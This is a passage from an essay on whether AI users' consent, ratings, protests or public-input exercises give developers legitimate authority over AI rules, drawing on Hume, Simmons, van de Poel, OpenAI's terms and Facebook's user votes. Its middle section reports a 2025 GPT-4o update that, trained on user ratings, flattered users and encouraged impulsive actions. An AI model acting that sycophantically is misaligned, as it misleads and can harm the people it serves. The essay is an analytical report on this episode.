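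David Hume replied in his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract". He argued that people can consent only if they believe they have a choice, and that people born under a government usually think they owe it allegiance from birth. Many also could not leave, such as a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves ...". He thought it absurd to say that this man accepts the captain's authority by staying.

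Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, but said it had very rarely existed. He thought people should obey governments mainly because society could not survive without them. For him, the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

ChatGPT's users are more like this foreigner than the sleeping passenger, because nobody is born a user and anyone can read the terms before signing up. The argument that use implies consent is therefore more promising for a software company than for the states Locke had in mind.

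### What silence has to mean

*Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons, 1979) defines consent as knowingly, intentionally and voluntarily giving someone else a right to act in an area where normally only you are free to act. It says tacit consent is just as binding as spoken consent, and differs only in that people give it by staying silent.

Simmons's example is a company chairman who announces that next week's board meeting will move from Thursday to Tuesday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the board has agreed. Silence has this meaning only under certain conditions:

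- The people concerned know that the situation calls for their consent.
- They have a definite period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
- They know when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

A chairman who asked objectors to signal by cutting off an arm would fail the last two conditions. Simmons concluded that very few people have ever tacitly consented to their government, because almost nobody has faced a choice like the one the board members had.

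Unlike Locke's traveller, people who tick a box to accept a contract have agreed expressly. But many users never tick one. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), using the service counts as agreement, and its *Europe Terms of Use* also treat use as one way of forming a contract. The American terms cover payment, ownership of what the model writes, forbidden uses and the handling of disputes. They also require users to comply with any other policies OpenAI makes available, but they never mention the Model Spec by name. Even a user who read every word would learn little about how OpenAI decides what its models may do to other people.

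OpenAI's case for release relies on the claim that nobody can reliably foresee what a new AI system will do. If that is true, users can't know what they are agreeing to either, beyond accepting that something unexpected may happen. People sometimes accept open-ended risks, as patients do in early drug trials, but only after someone has told them plainly that the risks are open-ended.

One procedure in OpenAI's terms comes close to meeting Simmons's conditions for treating silence as consent. The terms require most disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court, but a new user can opt out within 30 days by filling in a form. If OpenAI later changes the arbitration rules, users have another 30 days to reject the change and keep the version they last accepted. The deadline is clear, objecting is easy, and users who object keep their accounts. Silence from someone who knew about the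 clause could fairly count as consent to it.

Most changes to OpenAI's terms take effect as soon as the company posts them. It promises at least 30 days' notice only for changes that would materially harm users. Users who disagree with a change must stop using the service. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October, it invited comments but gave users no way to reject the new version and keep the old one.

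**The cost of refusing.** Here ChatGPT compares well with a state. Simmons doubted that staying in a country could count as consent even if the government helped people to emigrate, because they would still have to leave behind their home, family and friends. Someone who closes a ChatGPT account loses a useful tool and can usually find another. For a casual user that cost is bearable. (Whether departures push a company to change its rules is a separate question from whether staying counts as consent.)

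Locke's landowner can escape a country's laws by selling his land and leaving, but someone who gives up a chatbot is still affected by AI. A former ChatGPT user may still get a call from a scammer with a cloned voice, or compete for work with people who use AI. Quitting is the only available way to refuse, and it ends the benefits of the technology but leaves many of its burdens.

Under Simmons's definition, people can consent only to what is theirs to decide. If you ask an AI agent to tidy a drive you share with colleagues, you can permit it to delete your own files but not theirs. The October change to the Model Spec let users override a rule about controlling side effects. That rule partly protects other people, and users cannot waive that protection on their behalf, however many users agree.

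OpenAI could ask each user to accept or reject a rule about tone, and it already lets users adjust many settings of this kind. But it could not let users opt out of a rule against helping someone make a toxin, because the people most eager to opt out would be those the rule is meant to stop. Treating use as consent is most convincing for decisions that affect only the user, which also raise the fewest questions about authority.

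### Weaker kinds of consent

A defender of the argument might say that Simmons's standard for consent is too strict, since he himself allowed that an act can bind people as if they had consented when they have not. For example, baseball players may never agree to obey the umpire, but fairness can still require them to accept the umpire's decisions. Similarly, people who benefit from ChatGPT may owe it to other users not to bypass its safety measures. This is a good reason for users to follow reasonable rules, but it does not explain why OpenAI should set and enforce them, and it does not apply to people who have never used ChatGPT.

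Simmons warned against counting approval as consent, because approval is an attitude and consent is an act. An outlaw who detests the government may still be bound by an earlier oath to obey it, while a contented citizen may never have agreed to anything. OpenAI's figures show that more than a billion people return to ChatGPT every week. This suggests that they like it and find it useful, but it isn't evidence that they have authorised anyone to govern it.

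Some philosophers still defend tacit consent. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, drops the idea that people consent by living somewhere and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Under this definition, access to AI would be irrelevant to whether someone consents to how it is governed. A daily user who campaigned against OpenAI's rules would not count as consenting, but someone who had never opened a chatbot and had no complaint would.

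Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, gives a lawyerly reading of Locke in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which contrary evidence can defeat. It seems fair to presume this of someone who has used a service for years without complaint. But the presumption would cover only what that person could reasonably expect to be agreeing to, which brings back the problem of scope. Davis also thinks that, for Locke, people join a political society chiefly by seeking to vote in it, but no such vote is open to ChatGPT users.

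### When an employer or a school decides

Many people do not choose the AI they use. The agreement for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, is between OpenAI and the organisation. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, whoever signs up on behalf of an organisation confirms that they have the legal authority to bind it. An insurance clerk whose employer buys the service may then have to use it every day without having made any agreement with OpenAI.

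The clerk could refuse, but perhaps only by resigning. Discussing a very similar case, Simmons wrote that board members' silence would not count as consent if they could object only by giving up their positions and company benefits.

Even an account that an employee opened independently can come under the employer's control. If the employee used a work email address, OpenAI may move the account into the organisation's business account after the employee receives notice. An administrator can then read its contents and restrict or remove the employee's access.

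OpenAI requires users to be at least 13, or older where national law sets a higher age, and users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. If a teacher sets coursework that requires ChatGPT, a parent who objects has to weigh that objection against the child's grade. Permission given in that situation is legally valid, but it is poor evidence of what the parent thinks about OpenAI's rules.

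Employees agree to follow reasonable instructions when they take a job, and firms have always chosen their staff's tools. An employer therefore has a right to decide which software a clerk uses, but this does not give the software's maker a right to decide anything else. For example, an accountant who has to use a particular spreadsheet program has not endorsed its manufacturer's views on tax law.

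### Release as an experiment on society

Critics sometimes argue from research ethics that because doctors may not test a drug on people who have not agreed to take it, a company should not test an AI system on a whole society without consent. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, develops this idea in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. He argues that introducing an experimental technology is in effect an experiment on society because it will probably have consequences that nobody anticipated.

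OpenAI can hardly object to this description, since its case for iterative deployment starts from the same premise.

Martin and Schinzinger, two earlier writers on engineering ethics, proposed requiring a version of the informed consent used in medicine. Van de Poel thinks this does not work for technology, because the people whom a technology may affect are often impossible to identify in advance. If each of them had to agree, any one of them could veto the technology, however much everyone else stood to gain. The information that a rational person would want before agreeing may also not exist yet. And while participants in drug trials mostly bear the risks individually, an explosion at a chemical plant affects a whole neighbourhood, including people who voted against building the plant.

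Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with a broader set of safeguards. He took four principles of medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice) and examined how three codes for research on human subjects apply them, starting with the Nuremberg Code that followed the Nazi experiments. From these he derived 16 conditions for experiments with technology. Four of them take the place of informed consent. People subject to the experiment should know about it, be able to influence how it starts, runs and stops, and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should have approved it. Other conditions require the experimenters to monitor risks, expand gradually, avoid making society dependent on the technology, protect vulnerable people, and reverse or compensate for any harm.

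By these standards, OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and its reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that it monitors and adapts fairly well. But it has not expanded gradually. In July 2026, less than four years after launching ChatGPT, the company said it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

OpenAI does worst on democratic approval, since no elected body approved ChatGPT's release. Users can stop using ChatGPT or send feedback, but non-users affected by it can't usefully do either. Compensation is also limited, because OpenAI's terms cap its liability, to the extent the law allows, at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is more.

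Developers can reply that every new technology reaches society this way. The public did not vote on the telephone or the smartphone, and a society that demanded approval for every invention would have few of them. Van de Poel's own account supports much of this reply. He cites a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows how it will affect society, and by the time people know, it is often too entrenched to change. Van de Poel doubts that better forecasts can solve this problem, so he favours introducing technologies step by step and learning from the results, which is close to what OpenAI says it does.

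The reply shows that society can't avoid experiments, but not that every way of running them is acceptable. Every new drug also has to be tried on people at some point, which is why drug trials have rules. Leaded petrol also reached the public without a vote, and few people would consider its introduction a good example to follow.

Some philosophers doubt that such releases are really experiments. *Editors' Overview: Experiments, Ethics, and New Technologies* describes Kroes's argument that "control", in the scientific sense, loses its standard meaning when applied to a system that includes people as well as machines. If releasing a chatbot is not an experiment, perhaps the ethics of experiments do not apply to it. But people would still face unknown risks that they did not choose, and having less control over the release is a poor reason to take fewer precautions.

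A better defence for developers is that van de Poel treats his conditions as obligations that stronger reasons can override, rather than as a checklist. A parliament presumably need not approve a chatbot that suggests recipes. Its approval matters more when a system could harm many people at once, the harm could not be undone, and those people have no way to withdraw. For such cases, van de Poel replaces individual consent with a collective decision, and adds safeguards for individuals because a majority may sacrifice a minority. Legitimacy would then depend on public institutions rather than on anything users do.

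### The people outside the count

Even if use did amount to consent, most people would not have given it. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 report that cites Bloomberg.

Suppose 1 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people use AI and 60% of those users approve of some rule. That makes 600 million people, or about 7% of humanity. With ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, the figure rises to 720 million, or just under 9%. If all of those users approved, they would make up about one person in seven. These percentages leave out people who use only other companies' systems, and they count babies among those who have not approved. Correcting for both would raise the share, but not close to a majority.

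Wider access would not quickly solve this. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, are online (ITU, 2026). Even if all of them used AI and 60% approved of a rule, that would be 46% of humanity.

People in poorer countries and rural areas are also more likely to be offline. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The figures are 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside. Men are more likely to be online than women (79% to 74%), and people aged 15 to 24 more likely than everyone else (86% to 74%). A rule based on what users want would give the least weight to poor and rural people, even though a farmer who is offline can still be denied a loan because a bank's AI system misjudged the application.

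OpenAI says its users mirror the global workforce, citing equal numbers of women and men and more users earning under $100,000 than over it. The gender balance is an achievement, since more men than women are online. The income comparison shows very little, because the great majority of the world's workers earn far less than $100,000. A company could have more users below that line than above it and still serve mainly the well-off.

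Many political theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, which they call the all-affected principle. Under this principle, a chess club doesn't need outsiders to approve its rules, because those rules affect only the club. OpenAI's rules also affect people outside the agreement. Its terms forbid people to use what ChatGPT writes about someone to make important decisions about that person, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or a home. This protects people who may never have used ChatGPT. But an applicant whom a recruiter turns down on a chatbot's advice is not a party to the agreement, and OpenAI could drop the rule without asking applicants.

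The principle has well-known problems. Almost any important decision affects someone far away, so taken literally it would require worldwide votes on many issues. It can also be circular, because who is affected may depend on what the voters decide. Some theorists prefer to give a say only to the people a rule binds. That works well for tax law. It works less well for the rule about side effects, which restricts what users can get an AI agent to do, because a vote among users would exclude many of the people around them whom the rule protects.

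A more modest version of the principle avoids some of these difficulties by giving people a say without a veto or even a vote. For example, when a company or a regulator writes rules about hiring, someone who represents job applicants could take part, and the other participants would have to answer their objections. This version would not apply to most of the Model Spec, since a chatbot's tone affects hardly anyone except the person talking to it.

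### What opinion polls add

Polls of the general public at least include people who do not use AI. Austin cites American polls of this kind in which majorities supported federal regulation (57%), a pause (63%) and independent safety standards (86%). Platformer mentions a 2026 survey in which most voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

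These questions measure different things. The 86% figure is the most informative because the wording included a trade-off ("even if it slows down AI development"). The question about a pause covered both AI and data centres, so some people may have said yes because they were worried about electricity bills. Someone can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it down. The 57% figure is the most relevant to control because it concerns who should make the rules. All of these results are American, so they don't show what people want in Nigeria or Indonesia.

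Neither Austin nor Platformer reports separate results for users and non-users, but the overall figure of 86% limits how far apart the two groups can be. If half of Americans use AI, then even if every non-user supported independent safety standards, non-users would account for only 50 of the 86 percentage points. The other 36 would have to come from users, so at least 72% of users would support the standards. If more than half of Americans use AI, the minimum is higher.

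Many people therefore use AI but want someone other than its makers to set safety standards for it. This is a problem for anyone who infers consent from use. On Davis's view, for example, such evidence could defeat the presumption of consent. It does not prove that users reject all of OpenAI's authority, since a person could want independent safety standards and be happy for the company to decide everything else.

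Polls record attitudes, so they have the same limitation as usage figures. The 57% who want federal regulation have not authorised any particular regulator, just as satisfied customers have not authorised OpenAI. Polls could do more to test the weak claim. Asking the same people the same questions before and after they start using AI would show whether experience changes the rules they want, and in which direction.

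## Whether what users do changes the rules developers set

AI companies can learn what users want by watching what they do, as well as by asking them. Users rate answers, complain online, cancel subscriptions and switch to rivals, and companies sometimes change their plans as a result. Someone could argue that users therefore already have a daily say in governing AI, even without voting.

### What a thumbs-down records

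OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' reactions enter training. OpenAI takes a model that can already predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts.

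OpenAI considers users' reactions again just before it launches a new version. Once the version has passed the company's own checks, OpenAI tries it on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. The company looks at how these users rate the answers, which of two answers they prefer and how they use the product.

A rating can therefore help change how ChatGPT behaves for everyone, but it records a reaction to an answer, not a judgement about a rule. Suppose someone asks for a neighbour's private phone number and gives the refusal a thumbs-down. The rating looks the same whether the user dislikes the tone, thinks this request deserved an exception, or opposes the privacy rule altogether. The user may even support the rule, like Buchanan's billboard owner.

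Written feedback can carry more information. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in September 2025 that users had sometimes changed OpenAI's mind about what had seemed an easy decision. He said they had pointed out that blocking one thing also blocked something important. This is much closer to taking part in a debate about a rule, although OpenAI still makes the final decision.

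### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that gave too much weight to user ratings and made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The usual tests did not catch the problem. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, while some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company sided with the users and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

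Once everyone had the update, many users complained that the flattery made the model unusable, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Users helped to cause the flattery through their ratings and then helped to end it by complaining. These reactions are compatible, since people can enjoy a compliment and still not want an adviser who constantly flatters them.

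The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the ratings had pushed the model away from OpenAI's written rule, and the withdrawal brought it back. OpenAI kept the rule but changed its launch procedure, promising to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the ratings looked good.

This is good evidence for the weak claim, because wide use exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed and led the company to improve its procedure. But OpenAI had to decide which user reactions to trust. It wrote afterwards that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

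### Looser limits on images

At TED that same month, Altman attributed the looser limits on ChatGPT's new image generator to user demand. He said people did not want models to censor them in ways that made no sense to them, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

OpenAI had announced the change in March. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on preventing real-world harm. One of her principles, which Willison (2025) quoted with approval, was that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

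It is hard to tell how much users influenced the policy. Jang was explaining the rules for the generator's first day, so nobody outside OpenAI could have shaped them by using the finished product. Users' complaints about earlier tools may have had an influence, but Altman gave no figures for how many users wanted looser limits. The Decoder suggested competition as another possible cause, since rivals such as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted images less.

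The two explanations overlap, since a permissive rival is a threat only if users want permissiveness. But a company that fears losing customers has little commercial reason to consult someone who appears in a degrading picture and has no account. OpenAI's employees wrote both the old limits and the new ones.

### Complaining when there is nowhere to go

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change it from within (voice). A company loses money when customers leave, but it does not learn from their exit what went wrong. It can learn that from complaints, though it may find them easier to ignore. Loyalty affects whether people leave or speak up.

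Users can only pressure a developer by threatening to leave if they have somewhere else to go. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, applies this to AI and cites research showing that people may stay with an online service because of the data they have already put into it. Someone who has spent a year learning how one model responds can easily open an account elsewhere, but can't take that model with them.

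Users of GPT-4o faced this problem on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed the older model for most people. Protesters used the hashtag #keep4o on X to demand its return. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it, for example at work. Lai argues that many of the protesters could not exit, because they thought of their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so voice was their only option.

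Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The sample came from only 381 accounts, so it shows the arguments of committed protesters, not the views of most users.

The protest worked at first, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the model's warmth. It said their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a tone and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

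GPT-4o's reprieve came without a guarantee. In late September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. In *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners accused the company of breaking public promises and giving too little notice, but OpenAI kept to its date. Some users tried to build their own versions of the model, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Software developers could still use an older, fixed version through the programming interface, but according to Wu, OpenAI withdrew the later version there on 17 February.

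OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people. If the figure counts people on free accounts, who could not select GPT-4o, it also understates the model's popularity among those who could. But no company can run every old product forever, and there was a case for retiring this one because OpenAI had reported less unhealthy emotional reliance with GPT-5. The people most attached to a model may also be poor judges of whether it is good for them.

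Many of the protesters wanted more than access to GPT-4o. Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and had a language model sort them. In 46% of the 27,560 posts with a specific demand, users wanted the company to explain its decisions, respond to concerns or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. In a fifth, they wanted more control over which model they used, and in only 1% they asked for compensation or other redress. Wu had not yet tested how reliably the language model sorted the demands, so these shares are approximate.

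Unlike thumbs-down ratings, these demands were judgements about how OpenAI should make decisions. The company responded by keeping GPT-4o available for six more months and adding new settings for tone, but it did not give users a vote or a veto over the next retirement. On 11 March 2026 it retired GPT-5.1, one of the models the protesters' feedback had shaped, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

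### The boycott over the Pentagon contract

On Friday 27 February 2026, two weeks after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic had lost its own contract hours earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, put the value of OpenAI's deal at up to $200 million. Many users tried leaving ChatGPT in protest, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions.

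On the Saturday after the Pentagon deal, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295% more often than on the day before, according to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. One-star reviews in Apple's app store rose by 775%, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. ChatGPT downloads fell by 13% that day and Claude downloads rose by 51%, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. For the first time, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT in a day.

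These percentages are less dramatic than they look, since we can't tell from a 295% rise in deletions how many people deleted the app. QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million pledges by 5 March, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. That is about one user in 600, and some may not have kept their pledges. ChatGPT had also been losing market share before the boycott. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that Google's Gemini had grown from 14.7% to 25.2% of the chatbot app market. OpenAI's total audience still kept growing.

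These figures measure the size of the protest, not any change in the contract. They also don't show what the protesters wanted. The Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those Anthropic wanted, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Some people who deleted the app may have wanted firmer limits, and others no military work at all. OpenAI and the Pentagon still decided the terms, and in March Altman was still defending work for the government.

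Employees have sometimes had more success. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes Project Maven, under which Google used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract, and it then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. A company can usually replace a subscriber more easily than a skilled engineer. But companies can sign contracts that limit how far they can give way. Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with the Israeli government, bars them from halting services because of boycott pressure.

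### When Facebook let its users vote

None of these episodes gave users a formal vote. Facebook did between 2009 and 2012, in the fullest trial so far of user voting at a technology company.

In February 2009, Facebook users protested new terms that they feared would let the company use their information indefinitely, even after they left. Facebook withdrew the terms and promised a vote on their replacement. According to Facebook (2009), the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. Later policy changes could also go to a vote if enough people commented on them. Facebook excluded decisions about the timing and rollout of its products from this process.

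Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook*, count 12 proposals over the three years. Three of them went to a vote.

| Vote | Votes cast | Share of users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 640,000 | 0.32% | About 75% for the new documents | Waived the threshold and adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against the changes | Adopted them |
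| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% against the changes | Adopted them and ended the votes |

Facebook needed about 60 million people to vote on its governance in 2009 for the result to be valid, roughly 100 times the number who did, the Associated Press (2009) reported. It decided to treat the result as valid anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In June 2012 voters opposed the company's proposal, and Facebook declared the result advisory, as the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* records. The published rule allowed this because turnout was below the threshold, but Facebook had made an exception in 2009, when voters supported its proposal.

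Facebook's last user vote included a proposal to end such votes. Schrage (2012) announced for Facebook in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters wanted to keep the existing documents. Engelmann and colleagues put the number of active users at 1.06 billion, so a binding result needed 318 million votes, about 475 times the actual turnout. The result was therefore not binding, and Facebook adopted the changes the next day.

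The threshold had a sensible purpose, because 0.06% of users have a weak claim to bind the rest. But votes were almost impossible to win, even though it took only 7,000 comments to trigger one. Before the June vote, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems set up a website to help people post these comments. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (Schrage, 2012), Facebook complained that the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. It also argued that it had outgrown the system, since it now had over a billion users, was publicly traded and answered to regulators around the world.

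Facebook said it had publicised the last vote by email and in people's news feeds. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around that time and found many from users who had not heard about the vote or had discovered the notice in a spam folder. Voters had to use a special app and accept or reject the changes as a package. In 2010 an experiment on 61 million users had shown that Facebook's messages could raise turnout in a congressional election, but the company did not use comparable methods for its own votes. Better publicity would surely have helped, but it is hard to believe it would have produced 318 million votes.

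Unlike the votes, the comments had some effect. Facebook clarified its plans for sharing data with affiliated companies and for privacy controls. *Responding to Your Feedback* (Schrage, 2012) attributes these clarifications both to the comments and to talks with regulators, including Ireland's data protection commissioner, so it is unclear how much users achieved alone. Facebook could not remove the Irish regulator's authority by changing its own terms.

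In 2009, researchers had already called the voting process "democracy theatre", according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. That was a little harsh, since an outside auditor checked the results and Facebook had promised to follow them if turnout was high enough. The votes were much more like an election than ratings or downloads are, because each user's vote counted equally and everyone knew what the question was. But Facebook wrote the proposals, set the turnout threshold and could end the voting system, and people without accounts had no vote even if they appeared in other people's photographs.

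### Which decisions users have moved

User pressure has had the most effect on how a chatbot talks, which pictures it will make and how soon an old model is retired. OpenAI could change these things quickly and had a commercial reason to please the users who complained. Users have had much less effect on who makes the decisions. Their protests did not win them a binding say over future models, and Facebook's users lost the say they had.

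Altman told Carlson that ChatGPT should reflect the collective moral view of its users, and eventually of humanity, even where he personally disagreed. He also said it should not help people make bioweapons, because society's interest can outweigh a user's freedom. When Carlson asked who made such decisions, Altman said people should hold him accountable, since he or the board could overrule the staff. On this account, users' views are evidence about what OpenAI should do, and OpenAI's leaders have the authority to act on that evidence.

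## Whether public-input exercises run by developers transfer any authority

Some developers have asked members of the public what rules their models should follow. These exercises can include people who have never used a chatbot, and participants can give their views on the rules themselves, unlike users who rate a response with a thumbs-down. How much authority an exercise transfers depends on what the company is required to do with the answers.

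### Two scales for shared power

The best-known scale for public participation comes from American cities in the 1960s, where federal programmes against poverty and urban decay encouraged officials to involve poor residents. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, sorted what officials called participation into eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents' support or correct their behaviour. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents may hear from officials, give their opinions or sit on an advisory committee, but officials still decide, so Arnstein called these rungs tokenism. Residents gain real power only on the top three, where they negotiate decisions under partnership, have the dominant say under delegated power, and run the programme under citizen control.

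Philadelphia reached the rung of partnership. The city had written a federal funding application of more than 400 pages and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened a protest, rewrote the section on participation, and won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. Their organisation also received more than $20,000 a month, partly to hire its own staff, and planners had to settle any disagreement with it before sending a plan to the city council. Arnstein wrote that under partnership, neither side can change the agreed ground rules alone.

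Arnstein classed surveys as consultation, which she thought could be a legitimate step towards fuller participation. In Denver, for example, planners wanted to teach poor residents to be better shoppers because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their wages, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The consultation improved the plan only because the planners chose to listen.

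*Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ladder to AI and reduces it to four tiers. In the lowest, people are consumers who can at most fill in a survey or feedback form. In the second, companies use some public input in a process they own. In the third, governments set the rules. In the fourth, citizens have control, for example through assemblies that oversee how AI is deployed. These tiers mostly record who is in charge rather than how much say the public has, so a government agency that ignored everybody would still rank above a company that held a binding vote.

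Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, avoid this problem by asking, for each kind of decision, how much power the decision-maker has handed over. They based their Democracy Levels, which run from L0 to L5, on the levels engineers use to describe how much of the driving a human has handed over to a self-driving car. The table applies the Democracy Levels to OpenAI's rule about side effects and adds the roughly matching rung on Arnstein's ladder.

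| Level | What would happen to the rule | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | OpenAI writes it alone | Informing, at most |
| L1 | A public panel gives advice, which OpenAI interprets as it likes | Consultation or placation |
| L2 | The panel writes the rule, and OpenAI adopts it unless it uses a veto procedure set in advance | Partnership |
| L3 | OpenAI has to adopt the panel's rule if that is feasible | Delegated power |
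| L4 | Any plan to weaken the rule automatically triggers a binding panel | Delegated power |
| L5 | The public also decides when panels meet and how they work | Citizen control |

A high level does not guarantee a good process. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 when it rules on individual posts, because its rulings bind the company, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Facebook's user votes also had a formally high level, since enough comments could trigger a vote and enough turnout could make it binding. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, asking, for example, whether participants are representative and well informed, and whether the company can legally bind itself. Giving a poor process more power may only bind the company to a bad decision.

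### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that studies how public input can shape AI, to find out whether ordinary people could write one. CIP presented the project as a pilot of one of several methods it was trying.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a public-input exercise for which a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and geography. The organisers told participants that the results would help train a chatbot, then asked them to propose rules for it and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers supplied 21 example rules, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements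 and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

To choose among these, the organisers wanted to stop a large group from simply outvoting a smaller one. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the organisers then multiplied the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

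score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other would score only 0.38, even if the first group were much larger. The organisers chose the cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model.

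Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which was based on public input. The constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the two models did about equally well in mathematics and language. Huang and colleagues could not measure directly whether either model followed its constitution. They also did not ask participants what a model should do when two of their rules conflicted, which left the hardest choices to the model.

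The public constitution had little effect on Anthropic's products. Ovadya and colleagues report that the company used one of the constitution's clauses to train a model it released. They place the exercise at L1, because the public informed a decision Anthropic made. They say the same exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set out beforehand how it would edit the results and when it could reject them, and that a promise to adopt the results would have taken it to L3.

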